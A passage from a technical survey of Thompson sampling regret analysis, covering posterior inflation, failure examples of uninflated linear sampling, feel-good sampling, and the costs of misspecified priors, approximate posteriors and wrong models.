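whatever the learner does. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the right side is 138, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the uncertainties s(a_t) add up to at most about 1,200 over the whole game. In general they add up to order √(dT), apart from logarithms.

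### How the Bayesian proof works

Let U(a) = θ̂·a + w·s(a) be an upper confidence bound, with w large enough that θ·a is very unlikely to exceed U(a) for any action. In d dimensions, w has to be about √(d log T). Write A* for the best action and A for the action the learner plays. The loss in a round is

$$\theta\cdot A^*-\theta\cdot A=\big[\theta\cdot A^*-U(A^*)\big]+\big[U(A^*)-U(A)\big]+\big[U(A)-\theta\cdot A\big].$$

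The first bracket is almost never positive, because U is an upper confidence bound. The last bracket is at most 2w·s(A) when the confidence interval holds. Summed over rounds, it contributes √d × √(dT), or d√T, up to logarithms.

That leaves U(A*) − U(A). A UCB policy plays the action with the highest U, so this difference is never positive, whatever θ is. Thompson sampling may play an action with a lower U, but the difference averages to zero because, as in Bubeck and Liu's proof, A* and A have the same distribution given the history, and so U(A*) and U(A) do too. Thompson sampling therefore has Bayesian regret of order d√T log T. The information-based bounds of Gouverneur and colleagues give nearly the same rate.

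*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) compares the resulting bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling. Each bound is the expected sum of the confidence interval widths at the actions played, plus a penalty for the chance that the intervals fail, and this penalty is twice as large for Thompson sampling. But the UCB expectation holds θ fixed, while the Thompson sampling expectation also averages over θ drawn from the prior.

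The argument also requires the learner to sample from the correct posterior, so both the prior and the noise model have to be right. Whoever offers the actions must also know no more about θ than the history reveals.

### Optimistic draws at a fixed parameter

Once θ is fixed, A* is a fixed vector but A is still random, so U(A*) and U(A) no longer have the same distribution and their difference need not average to zero. If early data make the best action look poor, the learner may keep choosing other actions.

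Fixed-θ proofs use a different property. Let J(θ) be the mean reward of the best action under θ, and call a draw optimistic if its J is at least as high as the true one. Suppose the learner plays A, the best action for its draw θ̃. Imagine a second draw θ′ from the same distribution, with best action A′, and suppose that θ′ is optimistic. Then

$$\theta\cdot A^*-\theta\cdot A\;\le\;\theta'\cdot A'-\theta\cdot A\;\le\;(\theta'-\tilde\theta)\cdot A'+(\tilde\theta-\theta)\cdot A .$$

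The first inequality holds because θ′ is optimistic. The second holds because A is the best action for θ̃, so θ̃·A′ is at most θ̃·A.

The right-hand side no longer contains A*. It depends only on how much the rewards of A and A′ differ between plausible parameters. The learner is likely to play both actions, so the limit on total uncertainty covers them. Optimistic draws may be unusual, but if they make up a fraction p of all draws, conditioning on optimism can raise the average of a non-negative quantity by a factor of at most 1/p.

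Hamidi and Bayati bound the regret in terms of how often the learner's draws are optimistic. Let ρ be the largest likely distance between θ̂ and θ, measured in posterior standard deviations, and let the learner widen its posterior by a factor ι before sampling. If at least a fraction p of draws is optimistic whenever θ̂ is within ρ of θ, the regret is at most of order ρι√(dT/p), up to logarithms. Since ρ is about √d, the bound is of order d√T if ι and p are constants.

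Without widening, p may be very small. The estimation error has d components of about one posterior standard deviation each, so its length is about √d standard deviations. In an unlucky case, this error points almost entirely along A*, and θ̂ underestimates the best action's value by √d·s(A*). A draw's value for the same action has a standard deviation of only s(A*). The table gives the probability that a draw makes up this shortfall.

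| d | Draws from the posterior | Draws √d times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.16 |

The standard fix is posterior inflation, which multiplies the standard deviation of the draws by about √d. A draw is then optimistic with constant probability in any direction. With ι = √d, the regret bound becomes d^{3/2}√T. Agrawal and Goyal proved this rate in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) and noted that it matched the best bound then known for any computationally efficient algorithm. Abeille and Lazaric proved the same rate in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) using the fixed probability of optimism. For d = 100, the bound is ten times the d√T that UCB policies achieve. For several years it was unclear whether linear Thompson sampling needed the inflation or whether it was only needed for the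 proofs.

### An action that teaches nothing

Hamidi and Bayati settled the question with examples in which uninflated linear Thompson sampling loses a constant amount per round for a number of rounds exponential in d. In each example, the learner can play the zero vector, whose reward is pure noise, so playing it leaves the posterior unchanged.

Their intuition involves an adversary who knows θ. Let E = θ − θ̂ be the error of the estimate and C = θ̃ − θ̂ the deviation of the draw from the estimate. The adversary offers two actions, 0 and some A with θ·A positive and θ̂·A negative. The learner plays A only if C·A is large enough to outweigh the negative estimate. When the model is correct, C and E have the same posterior distribution and so about the same length. But the adversary can point A along E, whereas C points in a random direction and is nearly at right angles to A when d is large.

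Suppose d = 100 and the first 100 rounds offer one coordinate each. The adversary can then choose A so that its true mean is about 5 and its estimated mean is about −5. The sampled value of A has a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the estimate, so it is positive, and the learner picks A, with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Otherwise the learner plays 0 and sees only noise, so the probability is the same in the next round. The learner loses about 5 per round for an average of about 260,000 rounds before it tries A. With d = 400, the probability per round is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

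This does not contradict the Bayesian theorem, because the adversary uses knowledge of θ that the history doesn't contain. Hamidi and Bayati suggest that such an adversary could arise between two competing marketplaces, if the one with more data takes part in the other's platform through intermediaries.

Even without an adversary who tailors the action sets to θ, the same failure can occur if the learner's model is slightly wrong. The building block has two unknowns and three rounds. The first round offers only e₁, the second only e₂, and the third offers both. The learner assumes that the prior and the noise both have standard deviation 1. Suppose the prior is right but the rewards have no noise.

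After two rounds the learner has seen θ₁ and θ₂ exactly. It assumes that half of the variation is noise, so it estimates each at half of what it saw. In the third round it usually picks the one with the higher estimate. It sees the same reward again and moves that estimate from a half to two thirds of the reward, while the other estimate stays at a half. High values are therefore more likely to be corrected upward than low values are to be corrected downward, and the sum of the two estimates is too high by 0.054 on average.

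If the rewards had as much noise as the learner assumes, some of the high first rewards would be luck. The disappointing repeats would then cancel the bias exactly. For a true prior standard deviation σ and a true noise standard deviation τ, the bias is

$$\frac{\sigma^2-\tau^2}{6\sqrt{\pi}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2+2}},$$

so it disappears only when σ = τ.

A bias of 0.054 would do little harm on its own. Hamidi and Bayati stack d independent copies of the block, which makes 2d unknowns and 3d rounds. Every later round offers only 0 and A = −(e₁ + … + e_{2d})/√d. The true mean of A is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2 for every d. The d biases all have the same sign, so together they lower the learner's estimate of A's mean by 0.054√d. In the next table, the true mean of A is √2, so the learner should always play A.

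| Blocks d | Unknowns | Typical chance of playing A in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 10⁻⁷¹ |

Hamidi and Bayati prove that whenever σ and τ differ, regret is proportional to T for every horizon up to an exponential in d. They average this regret over the true θ, so the failure isn't confined to a few unlikely parameters. In their proof, it happens with probability at least 0.08. Data less noisy than the learner expects are enough to cause it. Their simulations of the noiseless case, with up to 262,144 blocks, show the same exponential growth in the waiting time. Because the exponent is small, a problem in this example is safe with a few hundred unknowns but not with 20,000.

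In their last example, the action set is fixed and the learner has the wrong prior mean. It assumes that the 3d unknowns are centred at 0, but they are centred at 1. The learner can play 0, A′ or A. Action 0 has mean reward 0. The mean reward of A′ is minus the sum of the first d unknowns, divided by √d. The mean reward of A is the sum of the other 2d unknowns minus the sum of the first d, also divided by √d. With d = 400, A′ has a mean of about −20 and A a mean of about +20. The first draw selects A′ with probability 1/4. If it does, the learner sees a reward near −20 and lowers its estimate of A′ to about −10. Its estimate of A also falls to about −10, because both rewards depend on the first 400 unknowns. The chance that a later draw puts A above 0 is then around 10⁻¹⁰, so the learner settles on 0 and loses about 20 in each round.

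Hamidi and Bayati note that an optimistic algorithm avoids these failures. As long as its confidence set contains θ, the upper bound for A is above zero, so a UCB policy plays A and corrects its mistake.

### When a little inflation is enough

The failures need an optimal action that lines up with the estimation error. If the optimal action changes from round to round and points in a random direction, it will rarely line up. Hamidi and Bayati show that inflation by a constant, up to logarithms, is then enough, provided that the learner's uncertainty isn't concentrated in a few directions. They measure the concentration by a thinness coefficient,

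$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}},$$

where the λ's are the posterior variances along the principal axes and λ_max is the largest of them. The coefficient is 1 if the learner is equally uncertain in all directions, and √d if all of its uncertainty lies in one direction. If ψ is large, the error lies mostly along one axis. A typical optimal action then picks up more of that error than a draw can make up.

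In the simulation, θ had 50 coordinates and each round offered 100 randomly generated actions. One version of Thompson sampling used no inflation, and another used the full amount, which is more than 7 here. A third inflated by 5 and switched to the full amount whenever the thinness ψ exceeded 2. Thinness stayed close to 1 in later rounds, and the third version's regret was much closer to that of uninflated sampling than to that of full inflation. Full inflation therefore protects against cases that a random stream of actions seldom produces, but it raises regret considerably in ordinary ones.

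### Rounded action sets

In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025), Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke show that linear Thompson sampling needs no inflation when the action set has a suitable shape. Their proof requires the set to contain a small ball around the origin and to have a smooth, strongly convex boundary, with no corners or flat parts. The unit ball meets these conditions, as do the sets where |a₁|^q + … + |a_d|^q is bounded, for any q above 1. Regret at every θ is then of order d√T log T, with a constant that depends on how unevenly the boundary curves. This was the first proof that unmodified Thompson sampling can have the best dependence on d at a fixed parameter in a structured linear problem.

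When the action set is the unit ball, the best action for a draw θ̃ is θ̃/‖θ̃‖, so any change in the draw changes the action a little. The learner therefore explores in every round, even when its draws are not optimistic, and it explores in proportion to its remaining uncertainty.

A rough calculation gives the rate. Let θ have length 1, and let v be the posterior variance in each direction at right angles to θ. Actions vary by about √v in each such direction, so each round adds about v to the precision 1/v, which gives v ≈ 1/√(2t). A small angle between the action and θ reduces the reward by about half its square. The error of the estimate and the deviation of the draw from the estimate each add about dv to the squared angle, so the loss in round t is about dv = d/√(2t). The total loss over T rounds is about d√(2T), or about 1,400 for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

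Hamidi and Bayati's examples break all of these conditions. When the only actions are 0 and A, a huge range of draws leads the learner to play 0, which gives no information. The unit ball also contains 0, but 0 is the best action only when the draw is θ̃ = 0, so the learner never plays it.

Russo and Van Roy's symmetry argument already showed that regret is equal at every θ on a sphere of known radius if the learner's prior is uniform on that sphere. Abeille and colleagues need neither a known radius nor a matching prior. Their analysis also explains that optimism proofs ignore the benefit of draws that aren't optimistic, which shrink the learner's uncertainty on average and so reduce its losses in later rounds.

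Many practical action sets have corners, including any finite list of products and any set defined by linear constraints. Nobody has fully described which sets allow uninflated sampling to reach d√T regret.

### Inflation as a discount on the evidence

Inflation was first used to make proofs work. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) gives it a statistical meaning. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood of the data to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so each reward counts as only a fraction α of a reward. With normal rewards and plenty of data, this multiplies the posterior variance by 1/α. Setting α = 1/d therefore widens the draws by a factor of √d, which is the usual inflation.

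Tempering can be applied to any reward distribution, whereas earlier proofs relied on explicit formulas for a normal sampling distribution. With α = 1/d, Jaiswal and colleagues prove a bound of order d^{3/2}√T log T on expected regret for a wide range of priors and reward distributions. If α doesn't shrink as d grows, their bound grows exponentially with d.

They also give a lower bound, which shows that the extra factor of √d is unavoidable with this much inflation. The actions fill the cube [−1, 1]^d, and every coordinate of θ is either μ or −μ, with μ of order √(d/T). The best action matches the sign of each coordinate, and each wrong sign adds 2μ to that round's regret. With α = 1/d, a drawn coordinate still has a standard deviation of at least about √(d/T) at the end of the game, so it has the wrong sign a constant fraction of the time, and the total regret is of order μ·d·T = d^{3/2}√T.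 For d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and μ = 0.01, their formula gives a regret of at least about 400,000, while d√T is 100,000.

For uninflated sampling, the same formula gives almost nothing, because with α = 1 and d = 100 it contains a factor of about 10⁻²³. It therefore doesn't show whether ordinary Thompson sampling does better on the cube. The theorem of Abeille and colleagues doesn't apply either, because the cube has corners.

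### Curved rewards and unknown functions

The same difficulty arises in models that extend the linear one. In a generalised linear model, the mean reward, such as the probability that a customer clicks, is an increasing function of θ·a. When the best action nearly always succeeds, its rewards vary little, and a learner should be able to use this. Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, prove a fixed-θ bound whose leading term is proportional to the standard deviation of the best action's reward. This standard deviation is about 0.1 if the action succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 0.5 if it succeeds half the time. Two earlier papers had claimed such bounds, but Perneczky and colleagues found errors in both proofs.

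Their own policy still inflates its draws, and its regret bound still grows as d^{3/2}. It also needs a warm-up in which the learner plays whichever action it is most uncertain about. The theorem's upper limit on the warm-up's length grows like d³ and already reaches millions of rounds for ten features and success-or-failure rewards. The learner could skip the warm-up by reweighting all its past data in every round, but the paper rejects this as unsuitable for an algorithm that processes data as they arrive. It is an open question whether the warm-up can be removed without this reweighting.

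For Gaussian processes, Roy and colleagues show that the inflation in existing analyses also amounts to tempering the posterior. Their approach avoids the ever-finer grid of points that earlier proofs placed over the actions. Even where their bound for the Matérn kernel is useful, it grows faster than the best possible rate. With ν = 2.5 in one dimension, it grows as T^0.67, while the best possible rate is T^0.58.

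### Favouring models with high rewards

Inflation widens the draws in every direction, including directions where optimism doesn't help. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) proposes a more selective remedy.

Zhang begins with a small example of the problem, with two actions and N candidate models of equal prior weight. Action 1 pays 0.5 under every model. Action 2 pays 1 under the true model and less than 0.5 under every other model. Thompson sampling plays action 2 only if it draws the true model, which has probability 1/N, and action 1 gives no information about which model is true. Regret is therefore at least 0.5T(1 − 1/N)^T, which is about 184,000 when N and T are both one million. The Bayesian regret under the uniform prior is at most 1, because the true model in this example has a prior weight of one in a million.

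For every past round, feel-good Thompson sampling adds a bonus to the logarithm of each model's posterior weight, equal to λ times the highest reward the model predicts for that round. In the example, the true model's log weight gains 0.5λ per round on each rival's, even while the learner plays only action 1. With λ = 1/√T = 0.001, the true model's weight reaches one half after about 28,000 rounds, by which time the regret is about 14,000. Zhang notes that a λ that starts large and then shrinks could reduce the regret in this example to a constant.

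The general proof splits the loss in a round into two terms:

$$\theta\cdot A^*-\theta\cdot A=\big[\tilde\theta\cdot A-\theta\cdot A\big]-\big[J(\tilde\theta)-J(\theta)\big].$$

The term θ̃·A − θ·A is the learner's prediction error at the action it plays. The observed rewards reduce this error, and in linear models its sum is at most of order d√T. The term J(θ̃) − J(θ) measures how optimistic the draw is. In the Bayesian setting its average is zero, again because θ̃ and θ have the same distribution given the history. At a fixed θ it can stay negative for a long time, as in all the failures above, and the bonus is meant to prevent this.

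This gives regret of order d√T up to logarithms at every θ, without the extra √d and without conditions on the shape of the action set. Zhang's bound is on expected regret. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* extends the rate to individual runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order d√T log(2T) + √T log(1/δ), so lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 4√T to the bound, up to a constant factor. The bound also holds for a variant in which the bonus counts only the current round's actions.

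The main drawback of the bonus is computational. For linear rewards with normal noise, the ordinary posterior is normal and easy to sample from. The bonus contains a maximum over actions, so the modified posterior is no longer normal and the learner has to sample from it approximately. Zhang adds that the general analysis may not give the best rates for problems with special structure, even for some versions of the ordinary multi-armed bandit.

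## What a wrong prior or a wrong model costs

Most of the Bayesian theorems above assume that θ comes from the learner's own prior. Fixed-parameter regret doesn't assume this, so its guarantees must hold however wrong the prior is. In a middle case, θ comes from a prior Q, the learner uses another prior Q̃, and we average the regret under Q. The loss from using the wrong prior then depends on how far apart Q and Q̃ are.

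### A slightly wrong prior

The density-ratio bound fails if Q̃ rules out something that Q allows. Total variation distance still works in that case, because it is never more than 1. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, used it to bound the reward that Thompson sampling loses by starting from Q̃ instead of Q. If mean rewards lie in [0, 1], the expected loss over a horizon of H rounds is at most

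$$2H^2\varepsilon ,$$

where ε is the distance between the priors. The bound holds for any pair of priors and any number of arms.

For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 20, a fifth of the most a learner could lose. For H = 1,000, it is 2,000, twice the most a learner could lose. The bound gives no information once H exceeds 1/(2ε), which is 500 rounds here.

The proof compares two learners, one with each prior. After the same history, their choices differ with probability at most the distance between their posteriors. That distance can be much larger than the distance between the priors. In the two-state example, suppose Q gives G a weight of 0.001 and Q̃ gives it none. If B has won 17 more times than it has lost, the learner with prior Q thinks G about as likely as not, while the learner with prior Q̃ still rules it out. But such a record is very unlikely when G has a weight of only 0.001.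 Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the distance between the posteriors, averaged over histories, is at most 2ε. The learners' choices therefore differ with probability at most 2ε in each round and 2Hε over the whole task. If they do differ, the loss is at most H.

Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. One of a very large number of arms gives a reward of nearly 1, the others give almost none, and playing one extra arm reveals which arm is the good one. The extra arm has probability ε of being the best arm under Q and probability 0 under Q̃. In each round, Thompson sampling with Q therefore has a probability ε of playing the extra arm, and after the first such play it gets a reward of nearly 1 per round. With Q̃ it never plays the extra arm and is unlikely to find the good arm among so many others. For H = 100 and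 ε = 0.001, the loss is about 5.

A Bayes-optimal learner would play the extra arm first under either prior, so the factor H² is partly due to a weakness of Thompson sampling. Any fixed policy has regret between 0 and H, so switching priors changes its average regret by at most Hε. The optimal policy for Q̃ therefore has at most 2Hε more regret under Q than the optimal policy for Q. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1000, this is 2 instead of 2,000.

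By the same argument, Thompson sampling's average regret under Q is at most its average regret under its own prior Q̃, plus Hε. For 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy's entropy bound limits the first term to 107, so the total is at most 108. The quadratic loss can therefore occur only with many arms and few rounds.

All of these bounds apply to regret averaged over Q, and regret at a fixed parameter can be much larger. If Q gives state G a weight of 0.001 and Q̃ gives it none, the learner always plays A, and its regret over 1,000 rounds is 100 in state G but 0.1 averaged over Q.

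Simchowitz and colleagues extend their bound to a class of algorithms called n-Monte Carlo. For these algorithms, changing the posterior by x in total variation changes the action probabilities by at most nx. The bound becomes 2nH²ε. Any algorithm that bases its choice on n draws from the posterior qualifies, so Thompson sampling, which uses one draw, has n = 1. An algorithm that always plays a certain arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being best does not qualify, because a tiny change in the prior can switch its choice.

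The class also includes a sampled version of the knowledge gradient, which plays the arm whose reward should most improve the learner's next decision. With 20 arms and ten samples at each of its two stages, n is 4,600. Over ten rounds, the bound is then informative only if ε is below about 0.00001.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Small errors in the prior matter most when tasks are short. A news site may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves, too few to correct a bad prior. But the site can estimate the prior from earlier readers.

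For success-or-failure rewards and independent Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues estimate the priors by playing a chosen arm at least twice at the start of each of many tasks. The mean and spread of the arm's win counts determine the two parameters of its prior. With K arms, the number of tasks needed to get within ε of the true prior grows as K² log K/ε². If the prior is normal and the arms may be correlated, it grows as K⁴/ε². These guarantees require many tasks. Reducing 2H²ε to 1 for tasks of H = 100 rounds requires ε = 0.00005, which makes 1/ε² 400 million.

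Their simulations needed far fewer tasks. In the first, each task had six arms, ten rounds and normal noise with standard deviation 1. The arms formed two groups of three, and the correlation between the means within a group was 0.9. Simchowitz and colleagues compared four versions of Thompson sampling over 10,000 tasks, with 100 repetitions:

| Prior used | Result |
|---|---|
| The true prior | Benchmark |
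| Independent standard normal means | Soon fell behind both learned priors |
| Learned means, arms assumed independent | Levelled off well below the benchmark |
| Learned means and correlations | Competitive with the benchmark after 5,000 exploration tasks |

The correlations help because a reward 1 above expectation from one arm should raise the estimates of the other two arms in its group by 0.45. A learner that assumes independence leaves those estimates unchanged. The benchmark comparison ignores the reward lost during the 5,000 exploration tasks. The learning curves also show the best exploration length for each point in time, which a real learner would not know in advance.

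Another simulation had 20 arms and 16 possible tasks with fixed rewards. Four of the tasks had a probability of 9/40 each, and the other twelve had 1/120 each. Four arms gave low rewards but quickly identified the task. Thompson sampling never played those arms, even with the true prior, because they were not the best arm in any task. The knowledge gradient with the true prior played one of them first and did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. It did nearly as well after learning the prior, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the accuracy of the prior.

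*Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) analyzes an algorithm that also learns a prior across tasks. The proof splits each task's regret into the regret of Thompson sampling with the true prior and the extra loss from using the estimated prior.

A learner can also do without an explicit prior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* trains a model on past tasks to predict each arm's next outcome from its earlier ones. In each round the learner uses the model to fill in all the outcomes it has not seen, and plays the arm with the highest average in the completed table. If the predictions are exactly right, this is Thompson sampling. If they aren't, regret averaged over the true distribution of tasks is at most

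$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,KT\log K}\;+\;T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,D}.$$

Here D is how much the model's prediction loss per arm on past data exceeds a perfect model's. If the model amounts to using a wrong prior for each arm, D is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the wrong one. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems where each round brings new information, such as the features of the next reader.

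In a simulation with ten arms and 500 repetitions, a neural network trained on 2,500 past arms had regret close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. But the second term of the bound grows in proportion to T, which suggests that a wrong prior could keep adding regret as T grows.

### A grain of truth

According to a familiar argument, a learner converges to the best policy with enough rounds if its prior gives the true environment any positive probability, however small, because the data should eventually outweigh the rest of the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues call this condition on the prior a "grain of truth".

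Some evidence supports this for priors that are wrong only in shape. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested normal, t, exponential and beta priors in simulations of games whose state changes as the players act. Heavy-tailed and skewed priors made early regret more variable, but regret grew at the same rate under all four. In *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning*, Liu, Devraj and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that assumes normal priors and normal noise when each reward is actually a success or a failure. If the assumed distributions are wide enough, the mistake adds at most a multiple of √T to a bound on Bayesian regret, so the extra loss per round shrinks to zero. A wide prior keeps every arm under consideration. Zhu and colleagues found that a wide prior adds only a one-off loss, even when it is correct.

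The grain-of-truth argument does not account for how long learning takes. By Liu and Li's rate, it can take billions of rounds when the prior weight on the truth is one in a million. In the two-state example with that prior weight on G, Thompson sampling has about a 0.1% chance of trying B at all in 1,000 rounds, so its regret in state G is almost 100.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* gives an example where the loss per round never shrinks, however long the horizon T. Each arm is labeled safe or risky with equal probability. Safe arms succeed half the time. Risky arms succeed with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the two rates are equally likely. The learner's prior is right about safe arms but gives a risky arm only a 1/T² chance of having the 3/4 success rate.

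A learner chooses between two arms for T rounds. With probability 1/2, one arm is safe and the other risky. The learner then plays the risky arm with probability 1/T² per round, so it has at most a 1/T chance of ever trying that arm. In half of these cases the risky arm is good, and the learner loses 1/4 per round by staying with the safe one. These losses alone make the average loss about 1/16 per round, or about 62 over 1,000 rounds and 62,500 over a million.

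As the paper explains, such losses don't contradict the classical guarantees, which hold the problem fixed while T grows. Liu and Li's lower bounds, like those of Simchowitz and colleagues, allow the hardest problem to change with T, so the prior weight on the truth can keep shrinking. In the example, it falls from one in a million at T = 1000 to one in a trillion at T = 1,000,000.

The two priors are far apart in total variation distance, which is almost 1/2 for each risky arm, although the paper calls the error in the prior minimal because the divergence D grows only as log T. At T = 1000, the penalty term in the paper's bound is about 1.8 per round, which is more than any learner can lose. The example therefore shows that a constant loss per round is possible, but not that the bound predicts the size of that loss.

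The loss shows up in Bayesian regret under the true distribution, and in frequentist regret wherever the risky arm is good. It barely shows up in Bayesian regret under the learner's own prior, because that prior gives those parameters almost no weight.

The confidence that does the damage here is also what makes a good prior useful. Thompson sampling with a correct prior plays an arm less than once on average if its prior chance of being the best is below 1/T. The paper uses this to prove that if S of the K arms have a higher chance than that, the Bayesian regret is at most

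$$(K-S)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,S\,T\log K}.$$

With K = 1000, S = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,580, compared with about 5,880 for a learner that has to consider every arm. A prior that gives every arm a substantial chance avoids that problem but loses this reduction in the bound.

### Approximate posteriors

Even with the right prior and the right model, the learner may be unable to compute the posterior. Software for complex models usually produces an approximation and tries to keep its divergence from the posterior small. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved that for any positive limit on this divergence, some approximations stay within the limit in every round and still make regret grow in proportion to T.

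They measure the error of an approximation A to the posterior P with a family of divergences that includes both directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖A) and KL(A‖P). The direction matters because each one misses a different kind of error.

KL(P, A) is large when the approximation A gives almost no probability to something likely under the posterior P, but it barely increases when A gives a little probability to something P rules out. Suppose the posterior puts all its probability on arm 1 being the best, but the approximation always gives arm 2 a 1% chance. The divergence is only about 0.01, yet the learner plays arm 2 in 1% of rounds forever. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, its expected regret over a million rounds is 1,000, while the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound is about 68. Extra exploration can't help here, since the learner already explores too much.

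KL(A, P) is large if A gives weight to something ruled out under P, but it barely increases if A drops something unlikely under P. In the two-state example, suppose the prior weight on G is 0.01 and the approximation drops G. The divergence is again about 0.01. The learner never plays B, so the posterior never changes and the error stays within the same limit forever. Exact Thompson sampling would play B about once in 100 rounds and would eventually learn the true state.

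Phan and colleagues show that both kinds of error can make fixed-parameter regret and Bayesian regret grow linearly, though the rates can differ greatly. When the approximation drops state G, the learner loses 0.1 per round in that state but only 0.001 per round on average under the prior.

They also simulated two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that favoured the worse arm. Over 100 rounds and 1,000 runs, sampling from a posterior 4.5 times too wide gave higher regret than exact sampling, and so did sampling from one 0.3 times as wide. The wide version kept playing the worse arm, while the narrow one mostly committed to it. The inflation that protects linear Thompson sampling at a fixed parameter can therefore increase regret in other problems.

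If the algorithm keeps KL(A, P) bounded, the learner can fix this by playing a random arm in round t with probability p_t, where p_t shrinks to zero but the p_t add up to infinity. It then plays every arm infinitely often, so the posterior concentrates on the best arm. Once that happens, an approximation with bounded KL(A, P) must put almost no weight on the other arms. Phan and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the rewards and the prior, the regret per round goes to zero at every fixed parameter, even if the bound is large.

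The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. Suppose the approximation may drop G until G's posterior probability passes one half. If G starts with a weight of 0.01, the learner needs about 57 plays of B to reach that point. With p_t = 1/t, random exploration produces only about four plays of B in the first 1,000 rounds, and reaching 57 takes around 10⁴⁹ rounds. With p_t = 1/√t, reaching 57 takes about 3,200 rounds.

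### Models that exclude the truth

The prior also cannot contain a grain of truth if none of the learner's candidate models is right. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out what Thompson sampling does in the smallest such case, with two arms and two models.

Call the models M and N, and let g_i be the true reward distribution of arm i. The average evidence that one play of arm i gives for M over N is

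$$D_i=\mathrm{KL}(g_i,N_i)-\mathrm{KL}(g_i,M_i).$$

If M fits arm i better than N does, D_i is positive and playing the arm raises the probability of M on average. Suppose M recommends arm 1 and N recommends arm 2. The signs of D₁ and D₂ then determine the long-run behaviour, except in borderline cases where one of them is zero.

| Case | Evidence from the arms | Long-run behaviour | Regret per round |
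|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Each arm's rewards favour the model that recommends it | Settles on one model, depending on early luck | Zero or the full gap |
| Uniform dominance | Both arms' rewards favour the same model | Settles on that model | Zero if that model recommends the better arm, otherwise the full gap |
| Self-defeating | Each arm's rewards favour the other model | Keeps switching between the arms | The gap times the share of rounds on the worse arm |

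If both models recommend the same arm, the learner always plays it, whichever model fits the data better. Dai and colleagues list zero regret for uniform dominance, but that assumes the better-fitting model also recommends the better arm. Suppose the two arms have true means of 0.50 and 0.45, model M predicts 1 and 0, and model N predicts 0.45 and 0.50. N fits both arms far better, so the learner settles on N and plays the worse arm forever.

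If M were true, KL(g_i, M_i) would be zero for both arms, so neither D₁ nor D₂ could be negative. The self-confirming and self-defeating cases can therefore arise only if both models are wrong.

Dai and colleagues illustrate them with a firm that sets prices while learning about demand. The firm knows sales fall as the price rises but misjudges how steeply. The numbers here are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The firm considers two models, in which average sales at price p are 12 − p or 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. Actual sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Each period the firm draws a model from its posterior and charges the best price under that model.

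| | Price 6 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales if demand is 12 − p | 6 | 8 |
| Average sales if demand is 8 − p | 2 | 4 |
| True average sales, steep demand (12.5 − 1.5p) | 3.5 (revenue 21) | 6.5 (revenue 26) |
| True average sales, flat demand (7.5 − 0.5p) | 4.5 (revenue 27) | 5.5 (revenue 22) |

When demand is steep, the firm underestimates how much a higher price reduces sales. At a price of 6 it sells 3.5 on average, which is closer to the 2 that the second model predicts, so the evidence favours lowering the price. At a price of 4 it sells 6.5, which is closer to the 8 that the first model predicts, so the evidence favours raising it again. The evidence drifts equally fast in both directions, so the firm never settles on a price. It charges each half the time and loses an average of 2.5 per period compared with always charging 4.

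With flat demand, the firm overestimates the effect of price, and each price produces sales that support the model that led the firm to choose it. The firm eventually settles on one price permanently. If it starts with even odds, it is equally likely to settle on 6, the better price, or on 4, which loses 5 per period. The expected long-run loss is again 2.5 per period, but any one firm ends up losing either 0 or 5.

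The fixed-parameter score includes these losses only if we calculate it at the true demand curve, which is not among the firm's models. Neither the worst case over the two models nor the Bayesian regret under the firm's own prior includes them. Both assume that one of the models is true, and in that case the models' predictions would be so far apart that a few periods of sales would usually identify the right one. A Bayesian score includes the loss only if the prior used for scoring gives some weight to demand curves outside the firm's models.

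With more than two models, the learner may drop some and keep switching among the rest. Dai and colleagues show that endless switching among all M models becomes unlikely as M grows. If the average evidence from each arm is random and as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one, the evidence can balance across all M models with probability 2^(1−M), or about 0.2% for ten models. If it can't balance, the learner eventually drops at least one model, but those it keeps may still recommend the wrong arm.

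## When each measure is justified

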